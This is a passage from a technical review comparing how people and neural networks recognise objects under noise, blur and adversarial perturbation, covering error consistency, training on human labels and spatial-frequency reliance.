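Children are a better test because they have had less time to learn. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Some saw eidolons, others pictures with a conflicting shape and texture, and 48 children and three adults saw salt-and-pepper noise, for which the 2018 study had no human data. Adults still scored far above chance when 35% of the pixels had turned black or white. Children aged four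 to six made more mistakes than adults, even on clear images, partly because they struggled with a few categories such as clocks and knives. But relative to accuracy on clear images, noise and eidolons affected these children about as much as they affected adults.

The group also estimated how many images a child has seen. If each eye movement to a new point counts as a new image, a 13- to 15-year-old has seen about 779 million. SWAG, a network with similar accuracy on the distorted images, processed about 7.2 billion during training, counting repeats.

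Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as an image. If a child sees one new image every eight seconds, a six-year-old has seen roughly 12 million. Another network, BiT-M, was trained on a similar number of different photographs, 14 million, and was about as robust as a child of six or seven. A child's images may also be better for learning, since children see objects move and can touch them. No child in the study was under four, so much of the relevant learning could have happened earlier. The study makes it unlikely that people need billions of images to become robust, but they may still need some experience with poor-quality ones.

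Jang and Tong favour the view that people acquire their robustness from everyday noise. Their experiments show that adults can still learn, and that a network with some training on mild noise then learns in a similar way. The experiments can't show where the adults' initial robustness came from, because an inborn ability to deal with noise could have given them the same starting point.

The objection matters most when someone uses the benchmark to claim that people *learn* better than networks. To test that claim, researchers would have to give people and networks comparable experience, for instance by training networks on mild rain, blur and darkness before testing them on eidolons. How people came to see well in bad weather doesn't matter to a developer whose camera has to work in the rain.

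## Training models to respond more like people

Developers can also use human responses to train a model, rewarding it for spreading its answers across categories as people do, for using the same parts of an image, or for finding the same things similar. Many researchers hope that this will make models more robust, because people are robust. Others hope that training a model to withstand attacks will make it more human-like. The two claims need separate experiments.

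Most of the studies test robustness by measuring accuracy on unfamiliar photographs or under adversarial attack (tiny changes calculated to produce a wrong answer). Only a few use the noise, blur and other distortions in model-vs-human.

### Training on the spread of people's answers

An ordinary label records one correct category, even when people disagree about the image. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) recorded this disagreement for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs only 32 pixels wide in ten categories. More than 2,500 people recruited online gave 511,400 answers, about 51 per image, with no time limit. The resulting dataset is called CIFAR-10H.

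The networks trained on these answers had the loss

loss = −Σ p_human(c) ln p_model(c),

where the sum runs over the ten categories c. Training tries to make the loss as small as possible. With an ordinary label, p_human is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. Suppose that 80% of people call an image a cat and 20% call it a dog.

| Model's probabilities | Loss with the label "cat" | Loss with the human answers |
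|---|---|---|
| 99% cat, 1% dog | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 80% cat, 20% dog | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The ordinary label rewards near-certainty, while the human answers reward the model for being as unsure as people are.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight convolutional networks with each kind of label. On 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images, training on human answers raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a set of less familiar animals and objects, such as gazelles that had to be classified as deer, it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 51.4%. The gain in percentage points grew as the test images became less familiar, which Peterson and colleagues emphasise, but the share of errors removed fell from about 6% to about 4%.

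The networks trained on human answers were also much less confident when they were wrong, which is useful if a system passes uncertain cases to a person.

The results under attack were weaker than the paper's title suggests. Under a one-step attack, average accuracy was about 25% for models trained on human answers and 21% for those trained on ordinary labels. A stronger attack, which repeats many small steps, reduced these figures to 1% and 0%.

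To test whether the answers to individual images mattered, the group took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them further with different labels. One version used the average human answers for each category, so every cat got the same label. The table shows the loss on 2,000 new photographs for four of the eight networks, measured against the correct labels (lower is better). The last column shows the results of training with a single human answer, drawn at random each time an image came up.

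| Network | Ordinary labels | Category averages | Each image's own answers | Own answers, drawn one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| DenseNet | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| PyramidNet | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| ResNet (pre-activation) | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

For these networks, using category averages alone gave between about three quarters and all of the best improvement. Most of the benefit on new photographs therefore came from information about which categories look alike, such as cats and dogs, and much less from information about which individual photographs people found confusing. Blending pairs of images and their labels, which requires no human answers, also lowered the loss for three of the four networks.

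### Training on the parts of an image that people use

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used data from an online game called ClickMe. A player marks the parts of a photograph that seem most helpful for recognising the object, and a network tries to name the object from those parts alone. The players' combined clicks give a map of how important each part of the image is to people. ClickMe provides such maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs.

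A network's own map shows how strongly its answer would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. The researchers call their training method harmonisation, and its loss compares the two maps:

loss = classification loss + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + λ₂ Σ θ².

Here g is the network's map and φ is the human one. Pᵢ makes increasingly coarse copies of each map, so the two have to match in detail and overall layout. The function z rescales each copy to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign keeps only the above-average regions. The last term discourages large values of the network's parameters θ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. For photographs without a human map, the network learns from the label alone.

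Before harmonisation, more accurate networks tended to have less human-like maps. The best match among 84 networks was 38% of the agreement between groups of people, and ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8% on ImageNet, reached only 22%. Harmonisation raised a vision transformer's match from 28.7% to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy by 4%. It also made EfficientNet's maps much more human-like but hardly changed its accuracy.

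The main experiments did not measure accuracy on noisy, blurred or attacked images. The closest test hid most of each photograph behind a noise pattern, leaving some of the important parts visible, and 199 people and the networks had to decide whether it showed an animal. As more of the object became visible, the harmonised transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, while the ordinary transformer needed more of the object to be visible. The benefit of harmonising therefore carried over to new people and a new task. But players of a similar game had marked the visible parts as important, which favours a network trained to use such parts. The harmonised transformer might do no better than an ordinary one if only unimportant parts were visible.

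### Training on judgements of similarity

People's choices of the odd one out of three pictures also show how they organise what they see. Given a dog, a fish and a shovel, most people would probably pick the shovel. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found that vision models poorly represent broad relationships like the one between a dog and a fish. One model represented lizards as similar to plants and fruit because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

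There were far too few human choices to retrain a large model directly, so the group worked in three steps:

1. They took a large vision model and adjusted its internal representation of images to predict people's choices and their uncertainty, using an existing dataset called THINGS. This "teacher" then predicted 61.7% of choices it had not trained on, where guessing gives 33% and the estimated maximum was 66.7%.
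2. The teacher judged large numbers of triplets of ImageNet photographs, giving a probability for each possible answer.
3. Other models, the "students", trained to reproduce these probabilities.

The students' loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, usually written Σ q ln(q / p), where q is the teacher's probability for an answer and p is the student's. It is 0 when the two probabilities match for every answer.

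The researchers then tested the retrained student models on a new set of human choices. When the three pictures came from very different categories, the original models matched people's majority choice between 36% and 57% of the time, and the retrained models matched it between 66% and 69% of the time. Individual people matched each other 62% of the time, so the retrained models matched the majority choice more often than one person matched another.

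Robustness also improved. Every model became more accurate on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, with gains of up to 9.5 percentage points. Accuracy also rose on four tests with new subtypes of familiar categories, and in 32 of 40 tests where a model saw only one labelled example of each category. This is the best evidence in these three studies that human data can improve robustness, but it concerns unfamiliar photographs and is of little use for judging robustness to noise or blur.

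It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the human choices. The student models were trained by a large teacher model that had already learned a great deal about images before it was adjusted to match those choices. Comparing them with students trained by the same teacher without the adjustment would show how much the choices add.

### When copying people lowers accuracy

A model can become more human-like without becoming more robust. In the study by Wolff and colleagues, blurring the test images made OpenCLIP's errors more like people's but lowered its accuracy.

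Their other experiment, in which they trained a filter on the benchmark itself, made the conflict explicit. They first worked out which pattern of right and wrong answers would agree best with people. The training then rewarded the model for naming the object on images where that pattern had a correct answer. On the other images, it rewarded the wrong category to which the model already gave the highest probability, so a correct answer counted against the model.

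Training a model to imitate human answers can help or harm its accuracy, depending on the human data. People with unlimited time are usually right, so their answers in CIFAR-10H mostly point a model towards the correct category. Answers from people who saw an image for only 200 milliseconds include many errors that a good model would not make. Human answers are most useful for improving accuracy where people still do better than the model.

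### Mixing two kinds of training

Image generators made unusually human-like errors when used as classifiers, which suggested that learning to generate images might make a model more human-like. But the generators also differed from ordinary classifiers in size, training data and design. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) varied only the type of training.

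An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of category y given image x. This is discriminative training. Generative training teaches a model p(x), how probable the image itself is. The two add up to a model of images and categories together:

ln p(x, y) = ln p(y | x) + ln p(x).

One network can learn both to classify images and to generate them. A classifier produces a score for each category, and comparing the scores gives the usual category probabilities. The researchers also treat the sum of the exponentiated scores as a measure of how probable the image is. For generative training, the network starts from an earlier sample and changes it in 20 small, slightly random steps to make it more probable. Training then raises the probability of real images and lowers that of the samples.

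A single coefficient α sets the balance. Training maximises

α r L_G + (1 − α) L_D,

where L_G is the generative part and L_D the discriminative part. The factor r rescales L_G so that both parts change the network by similar amounts. At α = 0, the network is an ordinary classifier. At α = 1, it learns only what images look like. The group trained 11 networks on ImageNet, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

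On the distorted images in model-vs-human, the hybrids had higher error consistency with people than either extreme. The most human-like network, judged on both accuracy and error consistency, had an α near 0.5 or 0.6. The paper describes the hybrids' accuracy on these images as strong, but their error consistency was lower than that of Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which were trained on far more data.

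The network trained at α = 1 was bound to classify poorly, because its training never rewards a correct category. The more informative result is that some generative training improved on the ordinary classifier at α = 0. The best α was about 0.3 for matching the ClickMe maps and 0.8 for matching the spread of answers in CIFAR-10H, so no single value makes a network most human-like in every way.

Chang Ortega and colleagues cite Wolff and colleagues' finding that blur reproduces part of the advantage of image generators. Shrinking the input can't explain the differences between the 11 networks, because they all received images processed in the same way. But generative training may have an effect similar to blur. When the group used the more generative networks to adjust a picture with conflicting shape and texture to make it more probable, the fine texture faded and the shape remained. Blurring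 the images for the network at α = 0 would test this. If its errors then became as human-like as the hybrids' errors, most of the benefit would come from ignoring fine detail.

### Are robust classifiers human-like?

In the 2021 measurements, adversarial training made a network's errors more human-like but reduced the network's robustness to ordinary distortions. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for remaining differences between adversarially trained networks and people.

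They took four leading classifiers with adversarial training: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. For each pair of classifiers they chose two categories, such as lion and race car, and searched for an image that one classifier would confidently call a lion and the other a race car. An image generator called BigGAN produced the candidates. A search program adjusted the generator's input for up to 500 rounds, trying to minimise

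−ln p₁(lion) − ln p₂(race car),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities. This is small only if both are confident. Because every candidate came from a generator trained on photographs, the results contained object-like forms, although some were strange or ambiguous.

The set has 1,008 images, three for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered category pairs. Sixty people each judged 168 of them online, so every image got ten responses. The participants chose between the two categories without a time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

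| Predictor of a person's choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other nine people | 85.0–86.8% |

Each classifier's figure covers only the images made to set it against another classifier. None of the figures differed significantly from 50%, the rate expected from guessing. People largely agreed with each other, so the images were not simply too ambiguous to judge. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the classifiers agreed with them between 45% and 55% of the time. When people said they were certain, agreement was between 48% and 53%.

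#### Why the scores are so low

The way the images were chosen lowers these scores. The two classifiers give opposite answers on every image, and people have to pick one of the two, so exactly one classifier matches each person's choice. The pair's scores must therefore average 50%, and so must the scores of all four classifiers, as they do in the table.

A classifier can score 50% here and still agree very well with people on other images. Suppose two classifiers each match people on 9,900 of 10,000 images, and each fails on a different 100. They disagree on 200 images, and each matches people on half of those. A study that used only those 200 images would report 50% for both classifiers, even though each matches people on 99% of the full set.

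But a single classifier could have scored above or below 50%. If one of the four had drawn the line between categories where people do, people's answers would have matched its answers in most of its disagreements with the others. Reznik and colleagues tested this by generating simulated human answers from each classifier in turn, with a realistic amount of disagreement between people. That classifier then scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. In the real data, none of the four had a clear advantage. The experiment shows that each classifier confidently makes errors that people don't, and that a search can find them, but it can't measure how common they are.

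#### What the other 17 models add

For a less biased comparison, the group tested 17 more adversarially trained classifiers that had not been used to create or select the images. On average, these models agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the models' agreement was a little over half as far above chance as people's. Each of the original four models scored about as well, from 64.6% to 72.0%, on images made to divide the other three.

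Most of the drop to 50% therefore came from targeting a particular classifier, but a gap of 14 percentage points remained without that targeting. Even this gap probably overstates the difference on ordinary images. Every image that people agree on fools at least one robust classifier, and the 17 classifiers had similar training, so they may share some of that classifier's weaknesses. Nobody ran a similar search for images that people would disagree on.

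Among the 17 classifiers, the more robust ones did not agree with people significantly more. But with so few models, a correlation has to be about 0.5 to be significant, and all of these models were fairly robust. The study also had no ordinary classifiers for comparison, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought these models closer to people. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier study, from 2020, that did compare robust and ordinary models, on simpler images, and found that people tended to agree more with the robust model.

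Both results make sense, because adversarial training uses only very small changes to photographs (here at most 4 steps out of 255 for each pixel). It removes some errors that no person would make, but it doesn't directly train the model on where the boundary between a lion and a race car should be in images very different from any photograph.

### Comparing many existing models

It takes less work to check whether existing models that are more human-like are also more robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, did this with 118 models and 106 of the Brain-Score tests. They attacked each model with a standard combination of four methods, changing pixel values by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

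| Average score on | Share of the differences in robustness it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Matching brain recordings | Up to 13% |
| Matching behaviour | 7.1% under the weakest attack, no significant relation under the other two |
| Engineering tests | Up to 27%, no significant relation under the strongest attack |

Explaining 7.1% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27, so how well a model matches human behaviour is a weak predictor of its robustness to attack. Under the two stronger attacks, scores on many of the individual behavioural tests correlated negatively with robustness. Tests of whether a model classifies by shape were an exception, with strong positive correlations under all three attacks.

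The correlation between shape bias and robustness to adversarial attacks does not show that teaching a model to use shape will protect it. Adversarial training raises both, so a few adversarially trained models could produce the correlation. Models from the same family also tend to resemble each other, so the 118 models provide less evidence than 118 independent ones would. And 106 tests with three attacks give 318 correlations, of which about 16 would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone.

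An experiment that changes one property and measures the effect on the other is stronger evidence. Peterson and colleagues ran one in which they changed only the labels, and found that training on human answers gave almost no protection against a strong attack.

### Telling a real gain from a fit to the benchmark

If training a model on the human responses in model-vs-human raises its error consistency with those people, the model may have learned something general about how people see, or it may have memorised which images these people got wrong. Wolff and colleagues trained a filter with 12,544 adjustable values on fewer than 12,000 images, and smoothed it to limit memorisation.

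A model can learn the habits of the individual people whose responses it is trained on, so it should be tested on different people. With four observers per distortion, one could train on two and test on the other two. Muttenthaler and colleagues went further and collected a new set of judgements for their test.

A model trained on human responses should be tested on photographs that were not in its training data in any version, including with a different distortion. Testing it against new observers who see the same photographs is not enough, because some images are hard for everyone and the model may have memorised which ones.

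**New distortions.** These need human responses too, and they have to look unlike the ones in training.

A control with shuffled human data shows whether the human responses themselves caused any improvement. The developer trains a second model in the same way, but first swaps the human responses between images. The swaps should stay within one category and one strength of distortion. Otherwise, a picture of a cat could be paired with responses to a picture of a truck, and the real data would look better only because the shuffled data were wrong.

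The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Training data | Accuracy on new distortions | Error consistency with new observers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 70% | 0.22 |
| Human answers, shuffled | 73% | 0.27 |
| Human answers, each with its own image | 73% | 0.29 |

Training on human answers seems to raise error consistency by 0.07, but training on the shuffled answers raises it by 0.05. Only the remaining 0.02 can come from how people responded to particular images, and the developer would have to train several copies of each model to check that this difference isn't chance. All of the gain in accuracy comes from something that shuffling preserves, such as softer labels or information about which categories look alike. Peterson and colleagues' category averages were a control of this kind and accounted for most of the improvement.

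The right way to shuffle depends on the data. ClickMe maps swapped between images still highlight the middle of the photograph, because most objects are there. This central bias matters because only half of the 84 networks that Fel and colleagues tested had maps more human-like than a single average map used for every image. For similarity judgements, one could adjust the teacher to shuffled choices and then train the students as before, which would also show how much the students learn from the teacher's earlier training.

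Shuffling needs no new participants, so it makes sense to do it first. If a model trained on the shuffled data does just as well, there is little reason to pay for new human responses.

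## What a difference between human and machine errors shows

A model that misclassifies different images than people do may recognise objects differently. But low error consistency (kappa) can also have more ordinary causes, such as a short viewing time or a wrong label, and high consistency doesn't prove that the model works as people do.

### Same errors, different methods

Similar errors are necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient, as Geirhos and colleagues explained in 2020 with the example of two sorting procedures, Quicksort and Mergesort. The two take different steps but return the same list, so nobody could tell from the result which one a computer had used.

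The same problem arises with networks. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that writing out a recurrent network's repeated passes as extra layers produces a feedforward network that computes exactly the same answers. The two networks would fail on the same images, so their errors couldn't show which of them is recurrent. Similarly, if a network with feedback solves a task, feedback is enough for the task, but a network without it might succeed too. Funke, Borowski and colleagues concluded in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021) that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks where earlier work had suggested it was.

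Observers who use the same strategy also reliably make the same errors only if chance plays a small part. Observers A and B, for example, each named 120 of 160 noisy photographs correctly and had a kappa of 0.33. They could both have used the same strategy if it always worked on 80 of the photographs and worked half the time on the other 80. On average, both would then be right on 100 photographs, only one on 40 and neither on 20, which matches their actual results. If the strategy instead had a 75% chance of working on every photograph, their expected kappa would be 0.

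A kappa well below 1 therefore suggests different strategies only if it is low compared with the kappa between people, whose errors are partly random. Most classifiers always give the same answer for the same image, so a model that shared people's strategy but not their random errors could agree with each person more than two people agree with each other. Random human errors alone can't explain why most models agree with people less than other people do.

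### Differences that come from the test

A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form. Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, which is what a person knows, from performance, which is what the person does. Developmental psychologists use the distinction too. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised.

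Sometimes a difference remains under a fairer test. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds, so researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone recommends treating machines the same way and gives three methods, each with an experiment in which an apparent difference shrank.

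| Method | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Give machines human limits | Researchers made small changes to images that had to fool networks looking through a simulated retina | The changes also misled people who saw the images briefly |
| Give people machine limits | People had to pick a label such as "crossword puzzle" for patterns that look meaningless | They picked the network's label more often than chance |
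| Adapt the task to each | Researchers looked for the smallest recognisable patch of an image, separately for people and networks | Accuracy dropped suddenly below a certain patch size for both, and not only for people |

These results don't show that people and networks are alike. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that people in the first experiment saw each image for only about 70 milliseconds, chose between two related categories such as cat and dog, and were right only about 75% of the time even on unchanged images. They doubt that changing pixel brightness by 1% could make someone viewing the image normally mistake bananas for a crocodile, although it is enough to fool a standard ResNet-50. In the second experiment, people guessed the network's label more often than chance, but they could still have disagreed with it often.

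Firestone also describes a difference that fairer testing didn't remove. Nine networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Poor eyesight or a lack of suitable labels couldn't explain this. But the result shows only a limit of those nine networks, which were trained in a particular way. Wichmann and Geirhos warn that no number of failed networks can prove that another one wouldn't succeed.

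#### How much the test matters for kappa

In 2026, Klein and colleagues removed the ambiguous photographs from the undistorted part of the 2021 data and found that average agreement between people fell only from 0.43 to 0.40. Shared wrong labels therefore can't account for much of this agreement.

The source of the photographs had a much larger effect. The kappa between ResNet-50 and a CLIP vision transformer was 0.67 on clear photographs from ImageNet's validation set, but 0.0 on clear photographs of the same categories from its training set. A likely reason is that ResNet-50 had learned the training photographs so well that it made almost no errors on them, and kappa is 0 whenever exactly one observer is perfect. When the photographs were noisy or blurred, their source made no difference. Kappa therefore depends on the images as well as the two observers, and a low value on one set of images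 is weak evidence of a low value on another.

Answer format and viewing time also affect the comparison, since Kul and Wills found that changes in both altered whether people or models were more accurate. Unequal accuracies limit how high kappa can be, so a test condition that lowers the accuracy of only people or only models can make their errors look less alike.

### Does the gap arise late in human vision?

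Some networks predict activity in the visual areas of the brain quite well, yet make different errors from people. One way to reconcile these findings is to suppose that networks resemble the first pass of information through the brain, and that people's answers diverge later because of feedback, memory or personal habits. Klein and colleagues call this the reconciliation hypothesis. If it is right, agreement between people and networks should be near zero when an image appears too briefly to recognise, because people are guessing. Agreement should rise to a peak with a little more viewing time, then fall with longer viewing as later processing influences the answers.

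To test this, researchers showed people images for six different durations between 8.3 and 267 milliseconds. A backward mask followed each image for 200 milliseconds. People then tapped one of eight categories on a touchscreen within 800 milliseconds after the image disappeared. The typical response came 694 milliseconds after the image appeared, compared with 863 in the 2021 experiments, where people used a mouse. Each person did 5,760 trials over two sessions of about two hours. The paper gives both eight and nine as the number of participants.

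The group compared the human participants' answers with those of ten networks from model-vs-human, including AlexNet, ResNet-50, two vision transformers and a version of Noisy Student. The networks' answers stayed the same throughout, and only the human viewing time changed.

People who saw an image for 17 milliseconds were right 40% of the time, whereas guessing would give 12.5%. At 267 milliseconds they were right on about 91% of noisy images and 87% of blurred ones. Agreement rose with viewing time, then levelled off, and never exceeded about 0.4, the level found in earlier work. From 17 milliseconds on, people agreed more with each other than with the networks.

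The differences therefore seem to begin early, or at least don't depend on long reflection. Klein and colleagues also found that people take 367 milliseconds to tap a highlighted button when there is nothing to recognise. After subtracting this and the time a signal needs to reach the later visual areas, they estimate that at most 200 milliseconds remained for feedback. That is little time, but they can't rule out some feedback. They suggest recording brain activity or rapid eye movements instead, to capture a decision before feedback can affect it.

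Low human accuracy at short viewing times also makes a peak in agreement harder to detect. The study's most modern networks were right on about 85% of the distorted images. At 17 milliseconds, people were right on about 40%, so their kappa with such a network could be at most 0.21. At 267 milliseconds, the limit was about 0.8 for noisy images. Part of the rise in agreement may therefore come from people's accuracy moving closer to that of the networks. The result is still evidence against the hypothesis, because a peak could have appeared at intermediate times, or with the older networks, which were much less accurate on distorted images.

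The group used only noise and blur for this comparison and says it is unclear whether the result applies to other distortions. They are fairly confident that no other network trained for accuracy makes reliably more human-like errors. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from ten networks, all from 2021 or earlier. In the same year, Athreya and Malladi found four commercial models that agreed with people on silhouettes about as well as people agreed with each other.

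### What a good score can't explain

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that vision scientists rely too much on benchmarks that reward prediction. A model can predict human responses without working the way human vision does, just as a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock despite having a different mechanism. They say researchers have to change one thing at a time to find out how a system works, for instance by comparing photographs with line drawings of the same objects.

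In one experiment, researchers added a small patch of pixels to each training photograph, with the position of the patch indicating the category. A network trained on these photographs learned to classify images by the patch. The researchers then compared the network with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. For every pair of images, they measured how differently the network responded to the two, did the same for the monkeys, and correlated the results. When they placed patches close together for categories with similar brain responses, the network matched the monkeys about as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

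This is a serious problem for the comparison with brain recordings, but less so for error consistency, since a network that depends on patches would fail on distorted images that lack them. Bowers and colleagues themselves use low error consistency as evidence that networks differ from people, but they object to averaging the results. Geirhos and colleagues designed the 17 image sets to answer separate questions, such as whether an observer needs texture. Brain-Score combines the sets into a single average, which doesn't show a model builder what to fix.

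*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, a 2026 post about this dispute, states the underlying rule that data support a claim only if the method could have shown the claim to be false. A high average kappa is weak evidence that a model uses the same features as people, because a model that uses different features might also score well.

#### It depends what the model is for

Wichmann and Geirhos agree with much of this criticism. In 2023 they called networks "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects. But they argue that how good a model is depends on its purpose. A statistical model has to predict what people will do, whereas a mechanistic model also has to explain why, using parts whose function we understand. A network may be an excellent statistical model but a poor mechanistic one. Someone who wants to predict which road signs drivers will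 misread in fog may not care whether the model works like a brain.

Even a purely statistical model of human recognition should fail on the images that people fail on, so average accuracy is not enough. One thought experiment involves two sets of images, one that people recognise easily and networks always get wrong, and another that networks do well on and people consistently get wrong. If people and networks recognised images in the same way, nobody could find two such sets. This is a good argument that they recognise images differently, but it doesn't show how large the difference is on ordinary images, because the sets contain only the most extreme cases.

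Others who replied to Bowers and colleagues also defended networks as a starting point. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) see them as a general framework that researchers can extend to many psychological findings. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, look to training data and learning algorithms for a remedy. Neither reply shows that a good benchmark score is an explanation, but error comparisons can identify what needs explaining.

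### From a difference in errors to a mechanism

Work on spatial frequency shows how differences between human and machine errors might be explained. Spatial frequency is the number of pairs of light and dark stripes that fit across an image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine detail. An octave is a doubling of frequency, such as from 28 to 56 cycles per image.

To find out which spatial frequencies an observer needs, researchers add noise to one octave at a time and measure how much is needed to lower accuracy to 50%. The less noise this takes, the more the observer depends on that octave. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) reports results from this method for 14 people and 76 networks, using seven octaves and faint greyscale photographs from 16 categories. People depended on a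 band about one octave wide. The networks' band was two to four times as wide and included both finer and coarser detail.

The difference between the frequency bands that people and networks use explains more than a kappa does, because it predicts which noise will impair each of them. Noise outside the human band but inside the networks' band should impair networks but not people. The difference may also help explain why independent noise in every pixel was so hard for the networks of 2018. About three quarters of the power of such noise lies in the finest octave of the image, which people hardly use.

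In *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026) looked in the brain for the source of the narrow band. They scanned ten people who were looking at faint photographs with noise, and at noise alone. They then used a computer program to try to identify the photograph from the activity in each visual area.

| | First visual area (V1) | Later area (ventral temporal cortex) |
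|---|---|---|
| Range of noise that causes a response | 2 octaves | 5 octaves |
| Range of noise that disrupts identification | About 2 octaves | About 2 octaves |
| Noise needed to halve the program's accuracy | Reference | 8 times as much power |

Later areas responded to a wider range of noise, but only noise in the same narrow band made the photographs hard to identify. The group suggests that V1 sets the band and later areas make the signal more resistant to noise. This would fit the early difference that Klein and colleagues found. But each image stayed on the screen for three seconds, and brain scans are slow, so activity in V1 could include feedback from later areas. The photographs also showed only ten different objects.

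#### Testing the explanation by changing the network

If the wide band causes the networks' errors, narrowing it should make those errors more human-like. Wolff and colleagues' experiment supports part of this idea. Blur made OpenCLIP's errors more human-like, but it also lowered the model's accuracy to the human level.

The same explanation worked less well for adversarial attacks, although the evidence looked convincing at first. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examined networks trained to match activity in different areas of the human visual system, along with several controls. Networks that relied more on the human band resisted attacks better, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

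They then trained other networks to rely on that band by scrambling the structure outside it in 30% or 50% of the training images. These networks did not become more robust, and some became less so. Favouring low frequencies helped a little. Despite the correlation of 0.98, relying on the human band thus seems to be a side effect of training on brain activity, not the reason such training protects a network. The study tested attacks, however, so the band could still matter for ordinary noise and blur.

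### Are human errors worth copying?

Whether a model should make the same errors as people depends on its purpose. A scientist modeling human vision needs the model to reproduce people's errors as well as their correct answers, but someone building a camera system wants correct answers even where people would be wrong. The distinction matters more now that models beat people on tests such as LAION-C.

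Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) found in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* that human-like errors and high accuracy can conflict. They used the confusion tables of people and 18 networks to estimate how much information about an image an observer needs to avoid serious mistakes, and how abruptly that amount changes. CLIP was about as accurate as people, but its changes were more abrupt. Some training on distorted images brought networks closer to people on these measures but lowered their accuracy. Other training, on one distortion or many, raised accuracy but made the changes smoother than in people. The study compared existing networks and did not train any on human errors, so it does not show that the two goals must conflict.

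There is also little reason for a model to copy errors caused by the test conditions. When someone misses an object after a 200-millisecond glimpse but would recognise it given another second, the short viewing time has limited their performance. A model that copies the error loses accuracy without learning anything about what people can recognise.

#### Human accuracy as a minimum

The strongest argument for a human standard in safety-critical work is that people already do many of these jobs. If a machine replaces a driver but recognizes objects less accurately in heavy rain, it adds a danger. This argument sets a minimum for accuracy, which a machine can exceed without making the same kinds of errors as people.

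Average accuracy can hide such dangers, though. A model might get 90% of images right where people get 80%, and still miss some objects that no person would miss. Developers can look for these by counting the model's errors on images that every person got right. Unlike kappa, this count doesn't penalise a model for recognising what people can't. It needs more than the usual four observers, because there is a 41% chance that all four will recognise an image that people get right only 80% of the time.

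#### Errors that users can foresee

Drivers know that fog is hard to see through, so they may watch a driver-assistance system more closely in fog. They have no such warning if the system fails on a clear day because of an odd texture. Human-like errors could therefore make a system safer to supervise, even at the same accuracy.

This is plausible, but kappa doesn't measure it. Two people can make many of the same errors even if neither can predict the other's. The experiment with the "crossword puzzle" patterns suggests that people can sometimes anticipate even strange machine errors when they know the possible answers. A direct test would ask users to predict when a system will fail, then check whether they intervene at the right moments. Low reported confidence can also warn users of a possible error. The networks that Peterson and colleagues trained on the spread of human answers were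 less confident when they were wrong. This may be more useful to a supervisor than making the same mistakes as people.

#### Different errors as a safeguard

When a person and a machine check each other's work, shared errors are the dangerous ones. If both have accuracy p, the share of images that both get wrong is

(1 − p)² + κp(1 − p).

The table shows the result for 1,000 images when each is right 90% of the time.

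| Kappa | Both wrong | Only one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 180 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 144 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 108 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

At a kappa of 0.4, the human and the model would both fail on 46 images, over four times as many as at a kappa of 0. Some of these errors would still be noticed because the two gave different wrong answers. A model that copied human errors perfectly would be worthless as a check, however well it modelled human vision.

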